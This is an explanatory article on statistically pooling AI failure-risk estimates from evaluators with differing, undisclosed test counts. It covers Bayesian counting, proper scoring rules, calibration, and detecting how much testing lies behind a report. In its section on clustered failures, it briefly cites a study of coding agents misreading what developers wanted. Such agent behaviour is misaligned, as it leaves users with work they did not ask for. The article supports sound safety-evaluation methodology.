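# Pooling risk estimates from evaluators who ran different, undisclosed numbers of tests

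## Why two equal risk estimates can deserve different weight

When several people each test an AI model and estimate the probability that it will misbehave, someone has to combine their estimates into one number. Statisticians call this opinion pooling or forecast aggregation, and the problem is much older than AI testing. Banks face it when several models predict whether a borrower will default, and doctors face it when colleagues disagree about a diagnosis.

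In the AI case, testers want to know the failure rate, which is the long-run share of test runs in which the model does a particular harmful thing, such as writing working malware on request. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so testers estimate it by repeatedly putting the model in a situation where it could do the harmful thing and recording whether it does. An evaluator is any person, team or AI system that does this privately and reports an estimate. The developer is the party that collects, pays for and pools the estimates.

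The trouble is that an estimate on its own carries no trace of how much testing lies behind it. Take three evaluators:

| Evaluator | Tests run | Failures seen | Reported probability that the next run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 20% |
| B | 98 | 19 | 20% |
| C | 48 | 1 | 4% |

(The reports differ a little from the raw shares. One failure in eight is 12.5%, for instance, and A reports 20%. The gap comes from the prior, which the next few paragraphs explain.)

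Suppose the developer sees only the last column. Whether she hears from A and C or from B and C, she gets estimates of 20% and 4%, which average 12%. If she had seen the test records, she would have put the risk at about 5.2% in the first case and about 14.2% in the second. If she releases models only when the risk is below 10%, the average would lead her to hold back in both cases, although the test records would have met her standard for release in the first.

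### From test counts to a probability

A prior is a probability distribution for the failure rate before any testing. Under the uniform prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, so 93% is as plausible as 3%. That is far too pessimistic for most harms, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and A, B and C all start from it.

Testing then shifts belief toward the failure rates that fit the results. If the true rate is θ and the tests are independent, the probability of one particular record with k failures in n tests is θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). To apply Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the prior by this expression and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a height proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1), so the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Because multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents,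 each failure adds one to a and each pass adds one to b. After testing, A holds Beta(2, 8), B holds Beta(20, 80) and C holds Beta(2, 48).

To get a probability for the next run, an evaluator averages over all the failure rates they still consider possible. This average is the predictive probability, and for a Beta distribution it equals a/(a + b). Starting from the uniform prior, that is

(1 + k) / (2 + n),

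which gives 2/10 for A, 20/100 for B and 2/50 for C. It is as if each evaluator had begun with two imaginary tests, one failed and one passed.

The denominator is the number of real tests plus the number of imaginary tests that the prior is worth. It is 10 for A, 100 for B and 50 for C, and it measures how firm each belief is. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum to define what philosophers call the resilience of a belief. Two people can hold the same probability with very different resilience, and new evidence will then move their estimates by different amounts. If A and B each ran ten more tests and saw no failures, A's estimate would fall by half, to 10%, while B's would fall to about 18%. Their uncertainty also differs before any new tests. A's distribution puts 95% of its weight on failure rates between roughly 3% and 48%, and B's puts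 the same weight between 13% and 28%.

A and B report the same risk partly because of the prior they started with. If everyone had started with a more optimistic prior, equivalent to ten imaginary tests with one failure, A would report 11% and B would report 18.5%. The choice of prior affects A's estimate more because A has so few test results.

### Adding tests and counting the prior once

The pooled estimate is the one the developer would reach if she had seen every evaluator's tests herself. Updating only requires counting tests and failures, so she can add up the evaluators' totals. A and C together ran 56 tests and saw 2 failures, so their pooled estimate is (1 + 2)/(2 + 56) = 3/58, or about 5.2%. B and C together ran 146 tests and saw 20 failures, so their pooled estimate is (1 + 20)/(2 + 146) = 21/148, or about 14.2%.

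She can do the same sum using only the reports and their total counts. Multiplying each report by its total count gives the number of failures, including the imaginary one. For A, 20% of 10 is 2, and for C, 4% of 50 is 2, which makes 4 failures in 60 tests. But A and C started from the same two imaginary tests, so the sum counts them twice. Removing one copy leaves 3 failures in 58 tests, or about 5.2%. A developer who forgot this step and only weighted each report by its total count would get 6.7%, which is still too high but much closer than 12%.

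For m evaluators with reports p₁ to pₘ and total counts n₁ to nₘ, and a prior with estimate p₀ and total count n₀, the general rule is

pooled estimate = [n₁p₁ + … + nₘpₘ − (m − 1)n₀p₀] / [n₁ + … + nₘ − (m − 1)n₀].

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, write the rule as a weighted sum. For A and C, the weights are 10/58 and 50/58. These add up to more than one, and the prior's estimate of 50% gets a weight of minus 2/58 to correct for double counting the prior.

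Babic and colleagues defend subtracting the shared prior with the example of two people who know nothing and each hold Beta(1, 1). If pooling simply added their counts, the group would hold Beta(2, 2), a firmer belief than either member had, without any evidence. Only what the members share from the start should be subtracted. If one evaluator learned something from testing a sister model last year, that counts as evidence and stays in.

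One counterintuitive consequence is that the pooled estimate can lie outside the range of the reports. Suppose a second evaluator, exactly like A, also ran eight tests and saw one failure. Both report 20%, but pooling their 2 failures in 16 tests gives 3/18, or 16.7%. The prior raised each evaluator's estimate above the observed failure rate of 12.5%, and it has less effect when there is twice as much evidence. In an everyday example from Babic and colleagues, the heads of marketing, finance and operations each independently put the chance that their company breaks even at 97%. If they are drawing on separate evidence, the company should be more than 97% confident.

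Forecasters call this extremizing, and Lichtendahl and colleagues measure it from the prior's estimate instead of from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, they count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% one. They prove that when evaluators have equal amounts of private pass/fail evidence, the pooled estimate always lies further from the prior's estimate than the plain average does. With unequal amounts, it can lie closer. B and C pool to 14.2%, which is closer to the prior's 50% than the average of 12% is, because B's hundred tests get more weight than C's fifty. A developer therefore can't correct the average by always moving it in the same direction, and needs to know how many tests each evaluator ran.

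Whoever pools the estimates also needs the test counts afterwards, to update the result when new runs come in. A pooled estimate of 3/58 includes the total number of runs, so ten more clean runs would move it to 3/68. Without that total, nobody can work out how far the same ten runs should move an average of 12%.

### Paying for an honest report

All this assumes that evaluators report what they believe. But an in-house team with a launch date may prefer to report a low risk, and an outside critic may prefer to report a high one. To encourage honest reports, the developer can wait until the reports are in, make a fresh run (a new test from the same source as the evaluators' tests), and pay each evaluator according to how well their report predicted the result. A payment formula is a proper scoring rule if evaluators maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe, and strictly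 proper if every other report gives them a lower expected payment.

Plausible payment formulas can fail this test badly. Suppose the developer pays each evaluator in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual result. An evaluator who believes a result has a 20% chance and reports r expects 0.2r + 0.8(1 − r), or 0.8 − 0.6r, and so does best by reporting zero. Another formula pays one unit if the result the evaluator called more likely happens. Abramson correctly lists it among the proper scores in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, but it isn't strictly proper. Someone who believes 20% expects 0.8 from any report below 50%, so reporting 20% is optimal but pays no better than reporting 5%.

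The Brier score does better. Let x be 1 if the fresh run fails and 0 if it passes. An evaluator who reported r receives

2rx − r².

An evaluator who reports risk r receives a score of 2rx − r², where x is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. This is the negative of the squared error, (r − x)², plus x², which the evaluator can't influence. If they believe the run will fail with probability p, their expected score is 2rp − r², which equals p² − (r − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when r equals p, so reporting p is the only way to maximize their expected score.

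Suppose the score is paid at $1,000 per unit, and evaluator A believes the run has a 20% chance of failing but would like the model to look safe. If A reports 20%, A receives $360 if the run fails and pays $40 if it passes, for an expected gain of $40. If A reports 5%, those amounts are $97.50 and $2.50, and the expected gain is $17.50. The false report therefore costs A $22.50 on average, which is $1,000 times the square of the 0.15 gap between A's belief and the report. The developer can add a fixed fee so that no evaluator loses money, without changing the incentive.

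In this example, the run passes four times in five, and the liar then comes out ahead. The penalty also depends on the square of the error, so shading 20% down to 18% costs only 40 cents on average. A bonus that depends on the launch could far exceed either amount, unless the developer raises the stakes.

The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, which pays log r if the run fails and log(1 − r) if it passes. An evaluator who believes p expects p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). The slope of this in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive below p, zero at p and negative above it, so reporting p again maximizes the expected payment. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, identify the expected loss from a false report as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero for a truthful report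 and positive for any other. With natural logarithms, A's false report of 5% lowers its expected payment by about 0.14 units. The main practical difference from the Brier score is at the extremes. An evaluator who reports a failure probability of exactly zero and then sees a failure loses an unlimited amount, which no fixed fee can cover.

Neither rule pays B more than A for the same report. Both believe 20%, and both expect $40 under the Brier score. Extra testing instead raises the payment an evaluator can expect before knowing what the tests will find. Abramson lists rewarding people for improving their information before they report as one of the properties of a proper score. With the uniform prior, someone who runs no tests can expect $250 on average across all possible failure rates. Eight tests raise that to about $317, and 98 tests to about $332. So the first eight tests are worth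 $67 to the evaluator, and the next ninety are worth about $15 in total, which may well be less than they cost to run.

### Honest reports can still be wrong

A scoring rule gives evaluators a reason to report what they believe, but those beliefs may still be poor. The usual standard for judging them is calibration. *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) defines this to mean that events to which someone gives a probability of 75% should happen about 75% of the time.

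An evaluator might sincerely give 4% to model after model while the models fail on 15% of fresh runs. The evaluator expects to earn $1.60 per run from the Brier score but averages $10.40, because unexpected failures happen to pay well under this form of the rule. Reporting a calibrated 15% would have averaged $22.50. The $12.10 difference gives the evaluator a reason to learn, if they ever notice it, but until then the developer is pooling a sincere estimate that is nearly four times too low. Seaver summarized the research up to the late 1970s as showing that individuals' probabilities are usually not well calibrated.

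Calibration isn't enough either. If failure rates across many models were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an evaluator who ran no tests and answered 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Seaver therefore lists a second virtue, extremeness, which means giving probabilities close to 1 to events that happen and close to 0 to events that don't. Seaver treats a proper score as measuring both calibration and extremeness.

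### What the model assumes

The combination of scoring and counting used here follows Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation for Aggregation*, and it needs several things to be true at once:

- Everyone starts from the same prior, and everyone knows it.
- All the tests come independently from one source with one fixed failure rate. No test turns up in two evaluators' records, and nobody's tests are harder than anybody else's.
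- Each evaluator updates correctly by Bayes' rule.
- Each evaluator wants the highest expected payment and nothing else.
- The developer can make fresh runs from the same source after the reports are in.

The payment and the pooling rely on different parts of this list. The developer needs only the last two to elicit an honest probability. Frongillo and colleagues point out that a score designed to elicit an average still does so when the assumed distributions are wrong, so the developer still has something meaningful to work from. The pooling is more fragile. If B's 98 tests were ten ideas reworded many times, they would not be independent, and a total count of 100 would greatly overstate what B knows.

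The assumption that evaluators care only about their average payment matters for safety work. If it holds, the form 2rx − r² and the plain negative squared error are interchangeable. But an evaluator who dislikes gambling will shade the report differently under each. Under 2rx − r², the gap between the evaluator's good and bad outcomes is 2r, which shrinks as the reported risk shrinks, so the evaluator will shade the report down, toward "safe". Under the plain negative squared error, the same evaluator would shade it toward 50%.

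### From Winkler's consensus to payment for evidence

The pooling half of the idea goes back to Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*. Winkler considered a decision maker who knows little about some quantity and must merge several experts' distributions into one before doing any Bayesian analysis. He compared several methods, including formulas and rounds of feedback or group discussion. One formula, which Seaver calls the natural-conjugate model, works with families such as the Beta distributions, in which combining two members gives another member. Winkler also let the decision maker weight the experts. He argued that the weights should sum to one if the experts' assessments were completely dependent, and to the number of experts if they were completely independent. Adding A's tests to C's at full value treats their assessments as completely independent.

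Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, generalized the approach by proving that a decision maker should multiply her own prior by a calibrated expert's distribution for a continuous quantity. Multiplying A's Beta(2, 8) by C's Beta(2, 48) gives Beta(3, 55), whose mean is again 3/58. This works because the shared prior is uniform, so counting it twice changes nothing. With any other shared prior, the developer would have to divide out the extra copy.

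For a while the evidence gave little reason to go to this trouble. Seaver had ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, assess probabilities under five arrangements that ranged from no contact to discussion until they agreed. Simple formulas such as the equal-weight average, applied without discussion, generally scored as well as the groups that had talked. He also noted that large changes in the weights of an average usually change the result only slightly. That is probably fair for general questions on which graduate students know about as much as each other, but it is a poor guide to evaluators whose test counts differ by a factor of twelve and whose estimates differ by a factor of five.

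The older work also didn't say how to set the weights when the decision maker can't inspect the evidence. According to Frongillo and colleagues, the closest earlier answer was a 2007 betting scheme by Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, which drew out both a prediction and its precision for quantities that follow a Normal distribution (a bell curve). Their own paper extended this to a wider range of distributions. In its opening example, Alice asks for the chance of rain tomorrow. Bob, who has spent the day studying radar images, says 80%, and Carol, who glanced out of the window, says 10%. Alice should give Bob's estimate much more weight, but only if she can find out who did what. A scoring rule can reveal this kind of difference between A and B if the decision maker observes two fresh runs afterwards and also asks each evaluator whether the two results will match, but not if she observes only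 a single run that passes or fails.

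## Scoring on one fresh run: failure counts reveal the amount of testing, pass/fail results do not

Evaluators A and B both report a 20% risk, A after 8 tests and B after 98. If the developer scores them on a single fresh run that either passes or fails, no payment formula will also get them to reveal who tested more.

Suppose she asks each evaluator how many tests they ran. Whatever formula she uses, each possible answer earns some amount u if the fresh run fails and some amount v if it passes. A and B both believe the run has a 20% chance of failing, so they both expect 0.2u + 0.8v from any given answer. If B expects to earn the most by claiming 98 tests, so does A.

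Frongillo and colleagues prove the general result as their Lemma 1. An evaluator who gives result x the probability p(x), and who would receive S(r, x) for report r, expects the sum of p(x) × S(r, x) over all possible results. The evaluator's tests affect this sum only through p. Payment can therefore draw out the predictive distribution, meaning the full set of probabilities for the next run, and whatever the developer can calculate from it, but nothing more. (A might still give the true number out of honesty, or because the developer can inspect the logs. The lemma limits only what payment can do.)

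There is a tempting way around this. A and B do differ in what they believe about the failure rate itself, since A holds Beta(2, 8) and B holds Beta(20, 80). The developer can't observe the failure rate, but she could make a stand-in for it. She would update the prior on the result of the fresh run, draw a random rate from the updated distribution, and score each evaluator's whole distribution against that draw. With the uniform prior, the draw has density 2θ if the run fails and 2(1 − θ) if it passes. A and B both expect a failure with probability 20%, so both expect the draw to have density

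0.2 × 2θ + 0.8 × 2(1 − θ) = 1.6 − 1.2θ.

Each maximizes their expected payment by reporting that density, which is neither A's belief nor B's. Frongillo and colleagues note that such a scheme works only if the developer could have calculated the evaluator's belief from the predictive distribution anyway.

A single pass/fail result can't support or contradict a claim about the amount of testing. Among all the models that a well-calibrated evaluator gives a 20% risk of failure, one in five will fail a fresh run, whether the evaluator ran 8 tests on each or 98. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves a version of this for machine-learning classifiers that output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. If outcomes match the mean of every such distribution, its spread adds no information about the outcome.

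People who train such classifiers want the spread to show how much a classifier has yet to learn. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a training loss that would make an honest spread optimal. They proved that none exists under either of two conditions. One covers losses that favor overly concentrated distributions, and the other covers losses that favor overly flat ones. Even without these conditions, the argument behind Lemma 1 shows that two distributions with the same mean have the same expected loss for every possible report, so honesty can't be the only best report for both.

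### When one run is enough

Correct pooling therefore depends on whether the predictive distribution already contains the information the developer needs. Two test records are interchangeable if they give the same predictions now and would still do so whenever the same further results were added to both. Frongillo and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that scoring on one fresh run allows correct pooling exactly when any two records with the same predictive distribution are interchangeable.

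A's and B's records aren't, because the same ten clean tests would move A's estimate much further than B's. The proof also uses this difference to show that pooling must fail without the condition. By Lemma 1, the developer can learn only 20% and 4%, whether she hears from A and C or from B and C. The correct pooled estimate is 5.2% for A and C but 14.2% for B and C, and no rule can produce both from the same pair of reports.

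Conversely, suppose the condition holds and two evaluators have reported their predictive distributions. For each report, the developer invents any test record that would have produced it, then pools the two records. Replacing the first invented record with the real one doesn't change the pooled prediction, because both records give the same predictive distribution and, under the condition, still do after the second evaluator's invented record is added. The second invented record can be replaced for the same reason. The developer therefore gets the correct pooled prediction without seeing a real record, and the argument extends to any number of evaluators.

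When the condition holds, it is usually because each predictive distribution fits only one total count. It can also hold when several counts fit, as in some yes-or-no questions where only the difference between two tallies matters.

### What a report of 20% leaves open

Under the uniform prior, a report of exactly 1/5 requires (1 + k)/(2 + n) = 1/5, so n + 2 must be a multiple of 5. The evaluator may have run 3 tests, or 8, 13, 18 and so on, up to 98 and beyond. Here are some of the records that fit, with the pooled estimate each gives when the developer adds C's 48 tests and one failure:

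| Tests behind the 20% report | Failures seen | Pooled estimate with C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 5.2% |
| 13 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 33 | 6 | 9.6% |
| 38 | 7 | 10.2% |
| 98 | 19 | 14.2% |
| 998 | 199 | 19.2% |

Under the 10% standard for release, the developer would release after 33 tests but not after 38. This assumes she knows how many tests C ran, although C's reported 4% would fit 23, 48 or 73 tests equally well.

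Frongillo and colleagues use a coin to make the same point. Bob reports that it is fair, and Carol reports that it favors heads by ten to one. Even if the developer knows that Carol saw 20 flips, they can't tell whether Bob saw none and repeated the prior or saw a thousand. Under the uniform prior, the pooled chance of heads is 91% if he saw none and 51% if he saw a thousand.

#### Guessing the number of tests

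The developer may have some idea of how many tests evaluators usually run, and Bayes' rule lets her use it. Under the uniform prior, an evaluator who runs n tests is equally likely to see any number of failures from 0 to n, so the number that leads to a report of 20% has probability 1/(n + 1). The developer therefore multiplies her starting probability for each n that could produce that report by 1/(n + 1).

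If she thought 8 and 98 tests equally likely, the weights are 1/9 and 1/99, and the odds are 11 to 1 in favor of 8. If she thought every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, 3 tests now gets a probability of 31%, 8 tests gets 14% and 98 tests gets about 1%. A round number like 20% is more likely to come from a small record because a large record has many more possible results.

The other reports also help her infer how many tests were behind the 20%. Suppose she knows that C ran 48 tests and saw one failure. If the failure rate were the same for both evaluators, one failure in 8 tests would be unremarkable, but 19 in 98 would be very surprising. The odds in favor of 8 tests rise from 11 to 1 to about 300 to 1, and her pooled estimate settles at about 5.2%. Disagreement between evaluators is evidence that at least one of them ran few tests, as long as they all tested the same thing. If the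 20% actually came from B, perhaps because B's tests were harder than C's, she would be badly wrong despite being very confident.

In *Eliciting Categorical Data for Optimal Aggregation* (2016), Ho, Frongillo and Chen built this kind of guess into their method for pooling multiple-choice answers. They assumed that whoever collects the answers knows how the number of observations varies from person to person, perhaps from experience of the market. That is plausible on a crowdsourcing site with thousands of workers, but less so for a developer who hires three testing firms.

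#### A prior with no collisions

The list 3, 8, 13 and so on comes from the uniform prior. With the more optimistic prior, worth ten imaginary tests with one failure, a 20% report would fit 5, 10 or 15 tests. With some priors, no two records give the same report.

With a Beta(√2, 1) prior, an evaluator who sees k failures in n tests reports (√2 + k)/(√2 + 1 + n). If another record, with k′ failures in n′ tests, gives the same report, we can cross-multiply and compare the two sides. Because √2 is irrational, the terms containing √2 must be equal on both sides, and so must the whole-number terms. The √2 terms are equal only if both records have the same number of passes, and the whole-number terms then require the same number of failures. Each report therefore corresponds to exactly one record, so by Theorem 2 the developer can pool correctly after a single pass/fail run.

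This helps only if reports have unlimited precision. Under this prior, one failure in 8 tests gives 23.182%, and 17 failures in 77 tests gives 23.188%. Anyone who rounds to a tenth of a percentage point reports 23.2% in both cases. Evaluators also have little reason to report more digits, because with the Brier score at $1,000 per unit, reporting one figure in place of the other costs a few ten-thousandths of a cent on average.

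#### The spread of one evaluator's reports

An evaluator who tests many models gives the developer something else to go on. Each report is a weighted average of the failure rate they observed and the prior's estimate:

(n × observed rate + n₀ × prior estimate) / (n + n₀).

*A hierarchical prior for generalized linear models* (2021) presents the same formula for a much wider class of distributions. With few tests, the prior keeps every report close to 50%, and with many tests the reports spread out almost as widely as the true failure rates do. Under the uniform prior, the variance of reports based on n tests is n/(n + 2) times the prior's variance of 1/12. The standard deviation is therefore 25.8 percentage points for someone who always runs 8 tests, 28.3 for 48 tests and 28.6 for 98, and it never exceeds 28.9.

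The hint weakens quickly as n grows. Telling 8 tests from 98 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take reports on about a hundred models, and telling 48 from 98 would take more than 7,000. The hint also depends on the models' failure rates varying as the prior assumes. If a developer sends out only safe models, the reports will be close together however many tests were run.

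Exact reports would reveal the number of tests sooner. Someone who always runs eight tests can report only multiples of 10%, and that would be fairly obvious after a dozen reports. But this hint, like the one from √2, disappears once people round their estimates.

### Counting failures instead

Scoring on one fresh run can reveal how much testing an evaluator did if the run has more than two possible results. Suppose each run is an hour of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, and the developer counts the failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of x failures is λ^x × e^(−λ) / x!.

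The matching prior for λ is a Gamma distribution. Gamma(ν, n) is like a record of ν failures in n hours, and its mean is ν/n. An evaluator who starts from Gamma(1, 1) adds the failures they see to ν and the hours they spend to n. Suppose evaluator D sees 4 failures in 9 hours and evaluator E sees 49 in 99. D then has Gamma(5, 10) and E has Gamma(50, 100), so both expect half a failure in the next hour.

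Their predictions for that hour still differ. D is less sure of the rate, so D gives higher probabilities than E both to an hour with no failures (62.1% versus 60.8%) and to an hour with three or more (2.0% versus 1.5%). With pass/fail results, two evaluators who agree on the probability of failure can't differ in this way, because a 20% probability of failure means an 80% probability of a pass.

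Reliability engineers use the same model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies it to failures per hour of driving, also assuming that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. In its example, 2,000 hours of lane-keeping data contain no failures, which under a flat prior gives an estimated rate of one failure per 2,000 hours. *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) addresses a problem similar to the developer's. Its data sources are often incomplete, so it fits a Gamma distribution to each source from whatever summary statistics are available. Unlike researchers publishing a study, D and E have a launch bonus at stake, so the developer has to give them a reason to supply honest statistics.

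#### Recovering the hours

Frongillo and colleagues do this by asking for two numbers, the expected count and the expected square of the count. (Their example is a bird-watching project that wants to know how long each volunteer spent watching.) If an evaluator reports r₁ and r₂ and the fresh hour brings x failures, the Brier score pays

2r₁x − r₁² + 2r₂x² − r₂².

The evaluator does best by reporting the true averages, μ₁ and μ₂. For D these are 0.5 and 0.80, and for E they are 0.5 and 0.755.

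The variance of the next count is μ₂ − μ₁². It has two parts. Even if the evaluator knew the rate exactly, a Poisson count would vary by an amount equal to its mean, μ₁. Uncertainty about the rate adds μ₁/n, which shrinks with testing. Setting μ₂ − μ₁² equal to μ₁ + μ₁/n and solving for n gives

n = μ₁ / (μ₂ − μ₁² − μ₁).

For D that is 0.5/(0.80 − 0.25 − 0.5) = 0.5/0.05 = 10. Subtracting the prior's imaginary hour leaves the 9 hours that D actually spent.

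The published paper and the longer version by Frongillo and colleagues mistakenly print the formula with plus signs in place of both minus signs. With plus signs, D's total count would be 0.5/1.55, or about 0.32, which is less than the prior's count alone and would mean that D had tested for a negative number of hours. Both versions state the averages correctly, and the minus signs follow from them. The error doesn't affect the result that pooling is possible, but software that used the printed formula would produce meaningless results.

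Even the correct formula is sensitive to small changes in the reported figure when n is large. If E rounds 0.755 to 0.76, the recovered total count falls from 100 to 50, and if E reports 0.75, the developer has to divide by zero. D's figure is less sensitive, since reporting 0.81 instead of 0.80 lowers the recovered count from 10 to 8.3.

The incentive is also weak. At $1,000 per unit, D would lose only $2.03 on average by reporting 0.755 to pose as E. The developer can multiply the payment for the second answer, but that payment already varies widely because it depends on squared counts. An honest D would pay $890 after an hour with no failures and receive about $44,000 after an hour with five, though D expects five failures only about once in 2,000 hours. Any strictly proper score would work in principle, so the developer might prefer one that pays based on the probabilities of different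 counts.

#### Other measurements

Some tests produce a measurement instead of a count. If the results are Normally distributed with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1, and the prior is also Normal, the evaluator's prediction for the next result has a variance of 1 + 1/n, where n is the total count. A total count of 10 gives 1.1, and a total count of 100 gives 1.01. To infer n, the developer has to know the variance of individual results exactly, because a predictive variance of 1.1 could also come from an evaluator who has run an unlimited number of tests and found that individual results have a variance of 1.1.

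Frongillo and colleagues also cover results that are spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum. Their example is estimating how many raffle tickets a fair has sold by asking people for their ticket numbers. An evaluator needs to remember only the highest number so far, ν, and the total count, n. The expected next number is nν/(2(n − 1)), and its expected square is nν²/(3(n − 2)). An evaluator with ν = 500 and n = 6 would report 300 and 125,000. The developer can recover n from those two reports by solving a quadratic equation. The prior requires n to be above 2, and the only root above 2 is 6. To pool several evaluators, the developer adds their counts as before but takes the largest ν.

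### Failures that come in clusters

The count formula treats any variance beyond the Poisson amount as a sign of little testing. But if failures come in clusters, the counts will have extra variance however long an evaluator tests.

Clusters are likely in red-teaming because a tester who finds a phrasing that works usually tries variations on it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes benchmarks with prompts built from a modest number of templates, so responses to prompts from the same template go right or wrong together. It also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one flagged prompt, about half of the sampled responses went wrong.

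Failures also cluster in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents, looking for misalignment such as misreading what the developer wanted. A session had a 51.9% chance of misalignment if the previous session in the same code repository had some, and a 33.6% chance if it did not. This may be because some repositories are harder than others, which would also violate the assumption of a constant failure rate.

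*Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026), which deals with counts in physics, gives clustered counts a variance of λ(1 + κ) instead of λ, where κ measures the excess. Suppose κ is 0.1 for red-teaming, and E knows this from long experience. E's 99 hours are then still worth about 90 hours of unclustered data. But E correctly predicts a variance of about 0.556 for the next hour, and the developer's formula converts that to a total count of 0.5/0.056, or about 9. E therefore appears to have tested for 8 hours, one fewer than D.

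More testing wouldn't help E much, because with excess κ the recovered count can't exceed 1/κ, which is 10 here. The mistake also gets worse as evaluators understand the model better. If E had never noticed the clusters, E would have predicted a variance of 0.505, and the formula would have returned the full 100.

Repeated ratings of the same item by one language model have a similar ceiling. With a correlation of ρ between ratings, no number of repeats can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten such ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The information is missing there because the model mostly repeats itself, whereas E's information exists and the developer has misread it.

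Asking evaluators for their raw test counts would lead to the opposite error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of related tests and ρ is the correlation within it. If B's 98 tests were ten ideas reworded many times, with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 18 independent tests. So a developer who worries about clusters can't trust either the stated number of tests or the number she infers from a single run. A second fresh hour would help, because clusters confined to one hour don't make the results of two hours more alike.

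### Two conjectures about other distributions

Pass/fail, Poisson and Normal results all follow exponential-family distributions, in which the probability of a result x is exp(θ · φ(x) − g(θ)) times a factor that depends only on x. The term φ(x) is the number, or short list of numbers, that an evaluator needs to keep from each test, and g(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Frongillo and colleagues end with two conjectures about all exponential families.

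Conjecture 1 is that one fresh run is enough exactly when the number of possible results exceeds the length of the list φ by more than one. A pass/fail run does not meet this condition, because it has two possible results and φ contains one number. Neither does a run graded as a pass, a minor failure or a serious failure, which has three possible results and two numbers in φ. A Poisson count meets the condition because it has infinitely many possible values and φ contains only one number.

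The paper's appendix explains why one run can't reveal n, the number of tests, when there are too few possible results. The average of φ then fixes the entire predictive distribution, so changing n has no effect on it. The paper also offers an intuition for why one run can be enough when there are more possible results. If n grows while the average stays the same, the evaluator's belief concentrates on a single θ, and the predictive distribution approaches the one for that θ. If it moved closer with every increase in n, each n would have its own predictive distribution.

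That half of Conjecture 1 is false as worded. Suppose each run consists of two unrelated prompts, one asking for malware and one for private data, and each prompt either passes or fails. There are four possible results and φ has two numbers, so by Conjecture 1 a single run should be enough. The standard prior for this family treats the two failure rates as independent and is equivalent to two imaginary runs. Under this prior, an evaluator who saw one failure on each prompt in 8 runs gives each prompt a 20% chance of failing, as does an evaluator who saw 19 on each in 98 runs. Both give a 4% chance to a double failure, 64% to a double pass and 16% to each mixed result. Their predictive distributions are identical but their evidence isn't interchangeable, so by Theorem 2 the developer can't pool their estimates. The counterexample doesn't apply to families like the Poisson, where φ is a single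 number with many possible values.

Conjecture 2 is that two fresh runs are always enough if the developer asks for the expected value of φ on one run and the expected product of its values on both. It appears to have no published proof or refutation. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) classes the 2015 method among those that need narrow assumptions about who knows what, and uses other questions instead, such as asking experts to predict one another's reports.

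A developer can recover n for the whole class if she elicits the variance of one run along with the two quantities in Conjecture 2. The appendix cites a 1979 theorem by Diaconis and Ylvisaker, by which an evaluator with hyperparameters ν and n expects φ to average ν/n on the next run. After seeing a result x₁, the evaluator would expect (ν + φ(x₁))/(n + 1) on the run after that. Raising φ(x₁) by one unit therefore raises the prediction for the second run by 1/(n + 1), so the covariance between the two runs equals the variance of one run divided by n + 1. For D, the variance is 0.55 and the covariance is 0.05. Their ratio is 11, so n is 10. Whether the developer can always recover n without eliciting the variance is an open question.

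## Scoring on two fresh runs: asking whether the results will match

If the developer makes two fresh runs instead of one, evaluators A and B no longer make the same predictions, because A thinks the second result is more likely to repeat the first than B does. Both still give the first run a 20% chance of failing, but A has run only 8 tests, so another result would change A's estimate more. If the first run failed, A's estimate for the second would rise from 2/10 to 3/11, or 27.3%, while B's would rise only from 20/100 to 21/101, or 20.8%.

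| Who is predicting | Both fail | Both pass | One of each | Results match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 tests) | 5.45% | 65.45% | 29.09% | 70.91% |
| B (98 tests) | 4.16% | 64.16% | 31.68% | 68.32% |
| Someone certain the rate is 20% | 4.00% | 64.00% | 32.00% | 68.00% |
| C (48 tests) | 0.24% | 92.24% | 7.53% | 92.47% |

A payment based on a single pass/fail run can't distinguish A from B, but one based on a pair of runs can, because A and B make different predictions about the pair.

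Frongillo and colleagues turn this into a method with two questions. Each evaluator reports the probability p that the first run fails and the probability b that the two runs give the same result (the match probability). They prove in Theorem 4 that these answers let the developer recover each evaluator's evidence and pool it correctly.

### From the match probability to the total count

Write c for an evaluator's total count, including the imaginary tests that the prior is worth. The evaluator's record then contains cp failures and c(1 − p) passes. After one more failure it would contain cp + 1 failures in c + 1 tests, so the probability that both fresh runs fail is

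p × (cp + 1)/(c + 1).

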